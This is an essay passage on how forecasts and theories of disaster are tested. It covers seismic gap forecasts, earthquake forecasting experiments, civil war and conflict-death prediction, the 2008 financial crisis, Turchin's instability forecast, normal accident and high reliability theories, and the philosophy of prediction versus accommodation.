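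The likelihood-ratio test compares the two forecasts directly. Nishenko gave one zone an 80% chance of its characteristic earthquake, and the null model gave it 3%. The zone stayed quiet. His forecast gave that outcome a 20% chance and the null model gave it 97%, so the result favours the null model by about 5 to 1. Another zone, which Nishenko gave 72% and the null model 9%, did have its earthquake, which favours his forecast by about 8 to 1. The product of the ratios for all 98 zones favoured the null model by millions to one in one earthquake catalogue and by tens of thousands to one in another. (Both catalogues had five filled zones, but only two were the same, because the catalogues give different magnitudes and locations for earthquakes.) Rong and colleagues also checked this ratio against simulated records.

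Because the characteristic magnitudes were uncertain, they repeated the tests with a threshold half a magnitude unit lower.

| Test | Nishenko, full magnitude | Null model, full magnitude | Nishenko, lower threshold | Null model, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Likelihood | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Likelihood ratio | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |

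The null model did better, but it failed the likelihood test at the lower threshold. Rong and colleagues did not regard the null model as proven and thought a model with clustering would fit even better.

### What the failure did and did not refute

Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, had tested the same forecast after five years, when two zones had filled instead of the 9.2 it implied. They gave three reasons why the forecast was too high. Nishenko had included some zones because they had had two or more large earthquakes in previous centuries, which exaggerated the earthquake rate. He had also left out the quiet periods before the first recorded earthquake and after the last. Finally, he had assumed that all the movement in a zone happens in earthquakes of one characteristic size, when smaller and larger ones account for much of it.

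The first two are mistakes in estimating a rate, and could be corrected without giving up the idea that gaps are dangerous. I made a rough calculation from the published zone probabilities, cutting all of Nishenko's probabilities by the same factor so that they add up to five. The ratio in favour of the null model then falls to about 70 to 1 in one catalogue, and the two forecasts are roughly level in the other. Most of the failure was therefore in the overall rate. But this correction uses the outcomes, and even so the gap forecast does no better than a null model that ignores the time since the last earthquake. A weaker form of the theory remains possible, but this test doesn't support it.

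The tests also did not challenge the more basic theory that strain builds up in rock and earthquakes release it. Rong and colleagues disputed only two further claims, that one large earthquake makes another less likely and that large earthquakes recur at fairly regular intervals. As Kagan and Jackson had noted in 1991, plate movement determines only the long-run average amount of slip. A fault can meet that average with several earthquakes close together and then a long period without any.

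Many seismologists went on using the gap theory. In May 2003, Rong and colleagues found at least 99 papers published since 1995 that mentioned seismic gaps in the abstract or keywords, 29 of them from 2000 or later. Most accepted the theory without addressing the failed forecasts. As of 2003, its proponents had published no response to the 1995 test. Some researchers may have had good reasons to think their own region was different, but scientists can hardly use a forecast to decide between theories if those who use the losing one don't discuss the result.

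### Fixing the rules as well as the forecasts

The gap forecasts were public before most of the earthquakes, but the testers chose the null model, the assumed advantage of red zones and the alternative thresholds later. The tests were therefore not fully prospective. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of scientists, was set up to run fully prospective tests. It defines in advance the region, the period, the range of magnitudes, the official earthquake catalogue and the tests.

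In the Californian experiment, research groups gave up control of their models. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, explain that the groups gave their code to a testing centre, where staff installed it and ran it every day. Each forecast gave the number of earthquakes expected over the next 24 hours in each 0.1-degree grid cell, broken down by magnitude. The code could use only earthquakes that had already happened, and nobody re-estimated the parameters during the experiment. The published database holds over 50,000 forecasts from 25 models by nine research groups.

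Most of these models assume clustering. In the standard one, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence or ETAS model, the expected rate of earthquakes at a given time and place is

rate = background rate + the sum of contributions from all past earthquakes

where each contribution grows with the magnitude of the past earthquake and fades with time and distance. A recent large earthquake therefore raises the forecast, whereas in the gap theory it lowers it.

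Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report results for August 2007 to August 2018 in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. They count 27 models and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, and focus on 21 models that forecast earthquakes down to that size.

Whether a model passes the test of earthquake numbers depends heavily on how much the count is assumed to vary. If earthquakes were independent, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. One ETAS model forecast 678 earthquakes, so under this assumption the count should have fallen between about 627 and 729 in 95% of cases, but the actual count was 579. Only two of the 21 models passed the Poisson test. However, earthquakes cluster, which makes the count vary much more. When the test used a negative binomial distribution,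 which allows for this, 20 of the 21 passed. The wider distribution is more realistic, but it is also easier to satisfy, so the 20 passes are weaker evidence for the models than they appear.

The only model that failed was one by Kagan and Jackson, the critics of the gap theory, which forecast too few earthquakes. A related model of theirs forecast far too many. Its files implied a rate several thousand times its published rate, and Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of the code behind both models. If the code is faulty, the models' results are not evidence for or against clustering.

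A direct comparison with a constant-rate model is more informative. Bayona and colleagues compared clustering models with a constant-rate model that had outperformed others of its kind over 15 years. They measured each clustering model's average advantage in log-likelihood per grid cell that had an earthquake. The two best clustering models had an advantage of nearly 5.85 from January 2009 to September 2010, a period that included the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and its aftershocks. From July to October 2012, the best clustering model had an advantage of about 0.8, which was not statistically significant.

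This is good evidence that earthquakes cluster over days and weeks. It does not directly refute the gap theory, because a fault could produce aftershocks for a year and then be safe for a century. None of the models predicted the main events. Every forecast was too low on the days when four of the large sequences began, and the forecasts remained too low for the first two days after El Mayor–Cucapah.

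### When the rivals share a theory

In Italy, researchers have mostly used the Collaboratory's methods to compare models that agree on the essentials. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) scored five models on weekly forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, issued on 5,514 days. Two were versions of ETAS, one belonged to another family of clustering models, and two were weighted averages of those three. The scores begin in April 2005, four years before the Italian experiment opened, so part of the evaluation is retrospective.

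If x is the expected number of earthquakes in a cell and y the actual number, their main score was

score = x − y × ln(x)

where lower is better. For forecasts of an expected number, it is the equivalent of a proper scoring rule. One weighted average came first, with a mean daily total of 2.69, and one of the ETAS models was second, with 2.71. The difference was too small to be significant. With squared errors instead, the ETAS model came first. It was also well calibrated, whereas three of the others often strayed outside the range that chance would explain.

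Brehmer and colleagues also found a flaw in the test that the Collaboratory had used to decide whether one model was significantly better than another. The test incorrectly estimated how much the difference between two scores varies by chance, so its p-values were unreliable. The flaw did not affect the ranking of the models. They add that a model may pass a test of consistency with the data and still be worse than a model that fails it. Comparing rival models on the same earthquakes is therefore a better way to choose between them than checking which ones pass or fail such tests.

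Neural models, which learn patterns from earthquake records with few assumptions about their form, pose a sharper challenge to ETAS. Earlier studies reported promising results, but in *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) found serious faults in a widely used benchmark based on Japan. Its designers had alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from aftershocks of the earthquakes it was supposed to forecast. They had also left out the period around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier. In addition, nobody had compared the neural models with a full version of ETAS.

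Stockman and colleagues built a benchmark from Californian records in which all the test data come after the training data. None of the five neural models they tested outperformed ETAS overall. Some did well in quiet periods, but they did worst during large sequences. One likely reason is that the neural models did not use the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the most recent events, as few as 20. The result is stronger evidence against these five models than against neural models in general. The test was also retrospective, as tests of new models on the Californian database will be, and Serafini and colleagues warn developers to train those models only on earthquakes before 2008.

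### Maps that look centuries ahead

Daily forecasts produce enough outcomes to rank even similar models. Building codes rely on maps of the shaking that each place should rarely exceed, and these maps are much harder to test. A common standard is the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years on average. Critics including the seismologists Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Francesco Mulargia say such maps have been poorly tested.

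The critics have a strong case when the map is tested at a single site. If the map is right, the chance of 50 years without excessive shaking is 90%. If the true danger is twice as high, that chance is still 80%, so 50 years without such shaking would favour the map by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

If a map is correct, about 100 of 1,000 independent sites should have excessive shaking in 50 years, give or take 19, so a map that understates the danger by half would be easy to detect. But neighbouring sites shake in the same earthquakes, and sites far apart may differ in ways that matter, so someone has to decide which sites to count together.

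Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, centre their answer to pessimists about forecasting on the choice of which events to treat as comparable, which they call an experimental concept. The tester specifies a collection of events, some observed and some still to come, and judges them to be exchangeable once certain explanatory variables are known, meaning that swapping the events around would not change the probability of the results. For a hazard map, the events might be whether each of a set of sites exceeds its mapped level of shaking within 50 years, and the variables might include the type of ground. Such a collection has a definite frequency, which the tester can compare with the model's prediction. The choice of events comes from outside the model, so the model's builders cannot redefine which events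 are comparable after a bad result.

The approach also works when experts are unsure of the frequency. Suppose their models estimate that 6% to 15% of sites will have excessive shaking, with a central estimate of 10%. If the actual share is 12%, the central estimate was wrong, but the result is within the stated range. If it is 25%, the experts misjudged their own uncertainty. Marzocchi and Jordan call this an ontological error. They prefer to derive the range before fitting the model to the test data, because this makes the test more severe.

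Pooling sites makes it possible to test long-term hazard models, but such a test mainly assesses the method behind the map. It is less useful to a city that wants to know whether its own part of the map is right. The judgement that the sites are comparable can also be wrong. Rong and colleagues made a similar judgement when they tested the gap theory. Large earthquakes in California are too rare to test it there, so they pooled zones around the whole Pacific. They argued that anyone who still applied the theory to a smaller region needed to justify doing so. A defender of the theory could reply that the San Andreas fault differs from the ocean trenches where many of the other earthquakes happened. Checking that would require evidence about the faults themselves, because the count of filled zones doesn't show whether they differ.

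## Do theories that explain past disasters predict new ones?

The seismic gap theory kept its appeal after its forecasts failed, perhaps because it gives a clear account of why large earthquakes happen. People credit such accounts with explanatory power, a term that has two meanings. In the statistical sense, it means that a model built from the theory closely fits known cases. In the mechanistic sense, it means that the theory correctly describes the process that produces the harm, such as how a government without money loses control of its countryside and rebels move in.

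Neither a close fit to past disasters nor a correct mechanism guarantees good forecasts. A close fit may come from overfitting, and a correct mechanism may depend on conditions nobody can measure in advance or have an effect too small to estimate from the available data.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warned that researchers in many fields infer predictive power from a good fit to old data. She describes a search of 1,072 papers in two leading journals on information systems. It found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven had built or tested a predictive model properly. She also showed why even the true model may not forecast best. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

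expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance of the estimate

Forecast error combines random noise that no model can remove, bias from using the wrong equation, and variance from estimating the equation from a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain disasters tries to remove the bias, while a forecaster cares only about the total error.

Leaving one genuine cause out of a model improves its forecasts if the cause's true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. Suppose poverty and drought are unrelated to each other, and both affect the number of violent incidents in a region each year. Random variation in the yearly count has a standard deviation of 10 incidents, and each standard deviation of drought adds half an incident. Leaving out drought adds 0.25 to the average squared error. Including it means estimating its effect, which adds about 1 with 100 observations,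 so the model without drought forecasts better even though it is wrong. With 1,000 observations, the estimation error adds only 0.1, and the model that includes drought forecasts better.

A model can therefore forecast better than its rival without describing the causes more accurately. Shmueli still wants researchers to test explanatory models on new data, partly so that their forecasts can be compared with the best available ones. If a theory's model does far worse, the theory probably leaves out something important.

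### Civil wars

In the 2000s, two statistical models dominated research on the causes of civil war. James Fearon and David Laitin argued that civil wars start where conditions such as poverty, weak government and mountainous terrain favour insurgency, and that ethnic diversity matters much less. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on rebels' opportunities to raise money and recruits than on their grievances.

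Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, re-ran both models and compared each variable's statistical significance with how much it improved prediction. They concluded that significance could be a very misleading guide to which variables matter. Research of this kind had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where wars would start.

For example, suppose researchers have data on 6,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), half of them in mountainous countries. Wars start in 72 of the mountainous country-years and 36 of the others. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the researchers can be confident that mountainous countries have more wars. But the yearly risk is only 2.4% in mountainous countries, compared with 1.2% elsewhere. A forecaster who knew about the mountains would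 reduce her Brier score by about 0.2%.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, tried Fearon and Laitin's model on later years. They took each country's estimated risk for 1999, the last year in the original data, and projected it over 2000 to 2009. If p is the yearly risk, the chance of at least one onset within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

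The count of years restarted whenever a war began. The model was taken to give a warning whenever P reached some threshold. Conflicts began in 40 of the 1,310 country-years.

| Threshold for a warning | Onsets caught (out of 40) | False alarms (out of 1,270) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 29 |
| 10% | 15 | 245 |
| 5% | 24 | 495 |

At the 10% threshold, about 94% of warnings were false. At the 50% threshold, both correct warnings were for Nigeria, in 2004 and 2009. Nigeria's risk was about 15% a year, and its accumulated risk passed 50% each time only after five years.

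This test is strange because it compares the accumulated chance that a war starts at some point in five years with the outcome of a single year. The accumulated probabilities add up to about 81 onsets, twice the actual number. Without accumulation, they would add up to roughly 19, half the actual number. Part of that shortfall may be due to a difference in definitions, since the Uppsala conflict data used for the outcomes usually include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, while Fearon and Laitin studied wars that killed at least 1,000 people.

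A threshold of 50% is also a harsh standard for rare events. Conflicts began in about 3% of the country-years, so even a perfectly calibrated model might never give any country a 50% chance in a single year. Scores that need no threshold are fairer. The model's Brier score was 0.03, about what a forecaster would have got by giving every country a 3% chance every year (though nobody knew in 1999 that 3% would be the right figure). Its AUC, a measure of discrimination, was 0.65. This means that a randomly chosen country-year with an onset had a 65% chance of getting a higher probability than one without, compared with 50% for random guessing.

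So the model could rank countries by risk to some extent, but it was a poor warning system. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that Fearon and Laitin did not set out to forecast. Poverty may still matter more than ethnic diversity, despite the weak forecasts. Those forecasts are a bigger problem for anyone who used the statistically significant variables to decide which countries needed help first.

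### The apparent success of machine learning

Machine learning finds patterns in data without requiring the researcher to specify in advance how each cause affects the outcome. Several political scientists reported that such methods predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, the standard older method, and some claimed near-perfect results.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked these claims in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the model on data kept apart from the training data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, the same four that claimed a clear advantage for machine learning. If the errors had fallen on papers at random, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 495.

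All the errors were forms of leakage, in which a model gets information during training that a real forecaster would not have. This can happen when researchers fill in a missing figure, such as a country's income for one year, by estimating it from similar cases. If the estimate is based on the whole data set, including the outcomes set aside for the test, it may contain a clue to whether a war broke out. The model then seems to predict the war from income. Stockman and colleagues found a related fault in the Japanese benchmark for neural earthquake models.

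When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, machine learning did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, its advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers, all of which had appeared in top political science journals.

Another problem was that nine of the 12 papers did not report how uncertain their comparisons between models were. One of the 12, by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, used theory to choose the variables and reported that the resulting model beat several alternatives. Its AUC was 0.85, but the test data contained only 11 onsets of war, too few to show whether using theory had helped. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the AUC and found no significant difference between this model and its rivals.

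### Forecasts of how many people will die

Forecasters can avoid leakage by submitting their forecasts before the events. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, and VIEWS (2026) lists the British, German and Canadian governments among its users. The project has also run competitions for other forecasters. In an earlier one, most teams forecast the change in deaths less accurately, by common measures, than a model that always predicted no change. Outbreaks in previously peaceful places were particularly hard to forecast.

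*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) set out the rules for the next competition before its forecast period began. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries forecasting deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, either by country or for squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. Because one year gives few outcomes to score, the teams also forecast deaths for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year.

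The organisers wanted a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because a single expected figure can hide the risk of a massacre. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two. It could also mean a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 120, and only this second case calls for a warning. The monthly death toll is zero about 87% of the time for countries and about 99% of the time for the small squares, so a forecaster can usually be right by always predicting zero.

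Mittermaier and colleagues report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) that their models consistently beat benchmarks built from each place's history of conflict, which is an improvement on the earlier competition. But the test on 2018 to 2023 was retrospective, so success in it is weaker evidence than success in the year to June 2025. Hegre and colleagues planned to evaluate all the entries on both periods in a separate article. Several entries also contain hardly any theory. One gives equal probability to each of a country's recent death tolls, so it cannot predict a change of trend.

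Past violence dominates conflict forecasts, which makes it hard to use them to choose between theories. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, demonstrated this problem with violence between communities in West Africa, such as the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. Some researchers blame competition for land and water, which drought makes worse, while others blame bad or biased local government. Mittermaier and Gottwick trained models on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020.

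When the models had no data on past violence, both sets of causes improved the forecasts, the environmental ones more so, but neither made any real difference once the models included that data. Differences between models were often smaller than differences between repeated runs of the same model.

Mittermaier and Gottwick think that models that leave out past violence are too unrealistic to trust. They prefer to measure how much each group of variables changes the full model's predictions. On this measure, governance mattered more than the environment. So the two methods support opposite theories, even though they use the same data. The second method doesn't settle the question either, because it shows what the model relies on, not what causes violence.

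The failure of these variables to improve the full model also does not refute either theory. If drought makes people fight, and people who have fought once are likely to fight again, last year's violence already reflects much of the effect of drought. Adding drought to the model then barely improves next year's forecast, even though drought started the fighting. New conflicts are a better test of the theories because there is no past violence to base a forecast on, but they are also the rarest cases and the hardest to predict.

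### Who suffered most in the 2008 crisis?

Economists had many explanations for the 2008 financial crisis, including weak regulation, inflated house prices and trade imbalances. Each suggests that some countries should have suffered more than others. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) tested over sixty possible causes against how badly different countries suffered.

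They compared 107 countries, using data on causes from 2006 or earlier. No single figure measures how badly a country suffered, so they treated severity as a hidden quantity with several visible symptoms. In outline, the model is

severity = g₁ × cause₁ + g₂ × cause₂ + … + error

symptom = k × severity + error

The symptoms were the changes during 2008 in national output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating, each with its own value of k. If a proposed cause mattered, its coefficient g should have differed clearly from zero.

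Rose and Spiegel found no such link for most of the commonly cited causes. They were therefore sceptical of early-warning systems, which have to predict when a crisis will happen as well as where. In a companion paper, they looked at ties to the United States, where the crisis began. Countries that held many American assets or exported a lot to the United States did no worse than others, and if anything slightly better.

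An update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011), tried other measures of severity and tested causes that other researchers had found useful. It still found few reliable indicators, though richer countries seemed to suffer more and countries with a current account surplus (roughly, those that earned more abroad than they spent there) seemed better protected. With more than sixty candidates, about three would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so a few significant results would not mean much.

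The negative result is striking because the researchers chose their list of causes after the crisis, which should have made a positive result easier to get. It counts against the view that these causes explain why some countries suffered more than others, but we can learn much less from it about why the crisis began. Reckless mortgage lending in the United States could have set off a worldwide panic that also hit countries with sound banks, and a comparison of national conditions would then explain little of the damage. Many of the proposed causes are also hard to measure, and errors in the data make a real effect look weaker.

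### Turchin's forecast of unrest

In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles in history, predicted growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnant wages, rising inequality, public debt and a surplus of graduates competing for elite positions. He also noted that American instability had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

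The theory behind this, structural-demographic theory, holds that societies become unstable when ordinary people grow poorer, elites compete for too few positions and the state runs short of money. Turchin combines these pressures in a political stress index:

stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Because he multiplies the terms, doubling all three makes the index eight times as high.

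In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020), Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against an international archive that counts events such as riots and anti-government demonstrations. Riots and demonstrations had both increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and the other large western European countries they examined, and they concluded that the forecast had been correct.

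The forecast deserves some credit, since Turchin published it ten years ahead and instability could have fallen. The main objection is that it was too vague to be clearly wrong. The letter gave no probability, no measure of instability and no minimum increase, and the forecasters chose the measures ten years later. A reader in 2010 could not have known whether the forecast would count as correct after a decade of large but peaceful marches, or after one with few marches but several assassinations.

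Even if everyone accepts those measures, the forecast's success is only modest evidence for the theory. If the theory gave a 90% chance of rising unrest, and someone who had never heard of it would have said 50%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8 to 1 in the theory's favour. Someone who expected unrest because of the 2008 crisis and the spending cuts that followed might also have said 90%, in which case the outcome does not favour either explanation. Several countries do not provide several independent tests, because protest spreads across borders. The calculations behind the 2010 forecast also covered only the United States, so the result in western Europe is weaker evidence about the index itself.

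Turchin could have made a much stronger test by using the index to rank countries and predict which would have the largest increases in protest, because a general rise would not have been enough to pass it.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

Accident researchers have an even harder task, because the two best-known theories of disasters in dangerous technologies give neither dates nor probabilities. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

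Perrow argued that two features make such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack to stop it. A nuclear plant has both features. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom spread fast.

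The strongest support for Perrow's argument is the number of possible combinations of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody can check how every group might fail together. Adding safety devices increases these numbers. Managers also face a dilemma when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience to procedure. Perrow claimed that better management could not eliminate such accidents, though he did not claim they would be frequent. He also claimed that society should abandon some technologies if the worst accident would be intolerable.

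Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others developed high reliability theory by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They found that these organisations did dangerous work every day with remarkably few serious accidents. Leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and reported small errors, and people and equipment backed each other up. Authority could also move to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. The same crew follows strict procedures in routine work and improvises in an emergency, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma.

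Much of the disagreement is about backups. If two safety devices each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 930 times. Perrow expects such hidden connections to be common in complex systems. The high reliability researchers think a vigilant organisation can find and remove many of them.

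### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the safety record of American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favoured high reliability theory. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. He then searched the records for near misses.

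On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots believed that war had begun, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

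In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the early-warning radar station there so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a broken communications link. This backup had created a new way for a false warning to arise. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

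Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He added that organisations often fail to learn from near misses because the people involved have reasons to hide or play down their mistakes. The Thule case in particular is good evidence for Perrow's mechanism, because a safety measure interacted with the rest of the system in a way its planners had not intended.

It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe was inevitable. A high reliability theorist can point out that the officer at Volk Field did stop the fighters, which is what a good backup should do. Sagan also looked for incidents in which safety measures failed, and there is no comparable count of the times they worked. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation makes accidents impossible. They had described what unusually reliable organisations do. (How much near misses reveal about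 the frequency of disasters is a separate statistical question.)

### What would count against either theory?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, made a more basic objection in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). Perrow's theory has no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so analysts who already know whether a system failed can classify it to fit the theory. Hopkins also argued that the theory applies to very few accidents, and that ordinary management failures, such as ignored warnings, explain many of the famous ones better.

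Nancy Leveson and colleagues criticised both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Normal accident theory's prediction that an accident will happen eventually has no deadline, so no accident-free period can refute it. Similarly, a defender of high reliability theory can say after an accident that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. Leveson and colleagues also objected that reliability is not the same as safety, because every part can work as designed while the system as a whole does something dangerous.

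These objections apply to the loosest versions of the theories. The versions that matter for policy differ on how much good organisation reduces accidents in equally complex and tightly coupled systems, and researchers could observe this. To test it, they would rate many plants on complexity, coupling and safety practices before the test period, using raters who did not know the plants' accident records. They would also define in advance which accidents count, and separate those in which several failures interacted from those with a single broken part.

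If high reliability theory is right, plants with better practices should have far fewer accidents caused by interacting failures, even among the most complex and tightly coupled plants. If Perrow is right, better practices should prevent many single failures but few interacting ones. A sharper test would be for a company to install an extra backup safety system at half its plants, chosen at random. A rise in interacting failures at those plants would be strong evidence for Perrow, and a large fall would be strong evidence against him.

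Theories of disaster are hard to test on new events because major accidents are rare. Suppose there are 100 equally complex plants, half of them well run, and a badly run plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year. If good practices halve that risk, researchers would need roughly ninety years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they counted smaller incidents that were fifty times as common, they would need about two years. But well-run plants may report more of their small incidents and so look more dangerous than badly run ones. The researchers would do better to count events that equipment records automatically, such as emergency shutdowns, and investigate each one the same way at every plant.

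## Does foretelling an event count for more than explaining it afterwards?

Perrow built normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, so its fit with that accident is no surprise. Many readers would have found the theory more convincing if he had published it in 1978, a year before the accident. Philosophers call it accommodation when a theory is fitted to evidence its author already knew, and prediction when the theory comes before the evidence. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes a widespread belief, which he calls the predictivist thesis, that evidence confirms a theory less strongly if people already knew the evidence when the theory appeared. He counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among its supporters.

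The thesis is puzzling because the book's publication date changes neither the theory nor the accident. An earlier book would have made the same claims about complexity and coupling, and the valve would still have stuck open in the same way. If evidence supports a theory because of a logical relation between the theory's implications and what happened, that relation is the same whether the book came before or after the accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant.

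But a scientist who fits a theory to her results and then claims to have predicted them seems to be cheating. *State of the field* cites the philosopher Michael Gardner's remark that this lie would be similar to fabricating results. If prediction deserves no extra credit, it is hard to see what she would gain by lying.

### Where the advantage could come from

John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill. He thought that a theory proposed before the evidence usually has some other reason behind it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the theory more credible. Colin Howson later made a similar point about theories with a gap that the evidence has to fill.

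Suppose geologists have two theories about landslides in a mountain district. The strict theory implies, from the physics of wet soil, that slopes start to fail once 200 mm of rain has fallen in ten days. The flexible theory implies only that there is some threshold, which is equally likely to be any of ten values from 50 to 500 mm. Records show that slides start at 200 mm. Supporters of the flexible theory set their threshold at 200 mm, so both theories fit the records perfectly. But if the theories were equally credible to begin with, the strict one is now ten times as probable as the other, because the actual result had only a 10% chance under the flexible theory. This is true even if the geologists had seen the records before proposing either theory.

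On this view, a reader who fully understands both theories does not need to ask which came first. Readers rarely understand them that well, however, and the order of events can then be a clue to something they cannot see.

Maher argues that correct predictions are evidence that the forecaster has a reliable method. He imagines one person who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another who recites the results after watching them. Both then predict that the next toss will be heads. Most people would trust the first person more, because guessing 99 tosses by luck is so improbable that he almost certainly has a reliable method, however strange that may be.

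Forecasters of disasters have much shorter records, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a forecaster has a method that never fails, and that otherwise his forecasts are no better than coin tosses. Five correct forecasts in a row would happen by luck one time in 32, so the reader's confidence in the method should rise from 10% to 78%. If the forecaster had instead fitted a theory to five known events, he would have succeeded with or without a good method, so the reader's confidence should stay at 10%.

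Roger White takes a similar view and compares a theorist to an archer. Hitting a target is evidence of good aim, unless the archer painted the target around the arrow. White thinks prediction keeps some advantage even for readers who know all the evidence, because nobody can fully check how reliable their own instruments and habits of reasoning are. A run of successful predictions is further evidence that they are reliable.

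Marc Lange showed that the coin example depends on the tosses looking random. If the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, the person who watched them is about as credible as the one who called them in advance, since anyone can see the pattern. So prediction matters most when readers cannot judge whether a theory describes a real pattern or only lists past events.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction by the danger of overfitting. They imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. Someone who knows only this has reason to expect better forecasts from Penny's theory, because an overfitted theory would probably have missed the rest of the data. But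 if that person can examine both theories and estimate how much each has overfitted, it no longer matters which theory predicted data and which was built to fit them. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is defective only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting.

Peter Lipton's related worry was that a scientist who must accommodate an awkward fact is tempted to fudge the theory. For example, chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, supporters of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Scientists are often poor judges of how contrived their own repairs are, so outsiders have some reason to be suspicious of any accommodation. A forecaster cannot fudge a theory to fit an event that has not happened yet.

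Accommodation can also have an advantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. Someone who has publicly predicted a landslide may be tempted to count a small fall of rocks as a success. The remedy is to let someone else record the outcomes, as the earthquake testers did when they named the official catalogue in advance.

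### When a known fact is a fair test

Mayo (2014) distinguishes three meanings of "novel fact": a fact nobody knew, a fact that no available rival predicted, and a fact that the theorist did not use to construct the theory. Under the third meaning, old evidence can count. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. According to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein did not use this shift to build general relativity, so the theory could easily have given the wrong value for it. The old observation was therefore a real test, which the theory passed.

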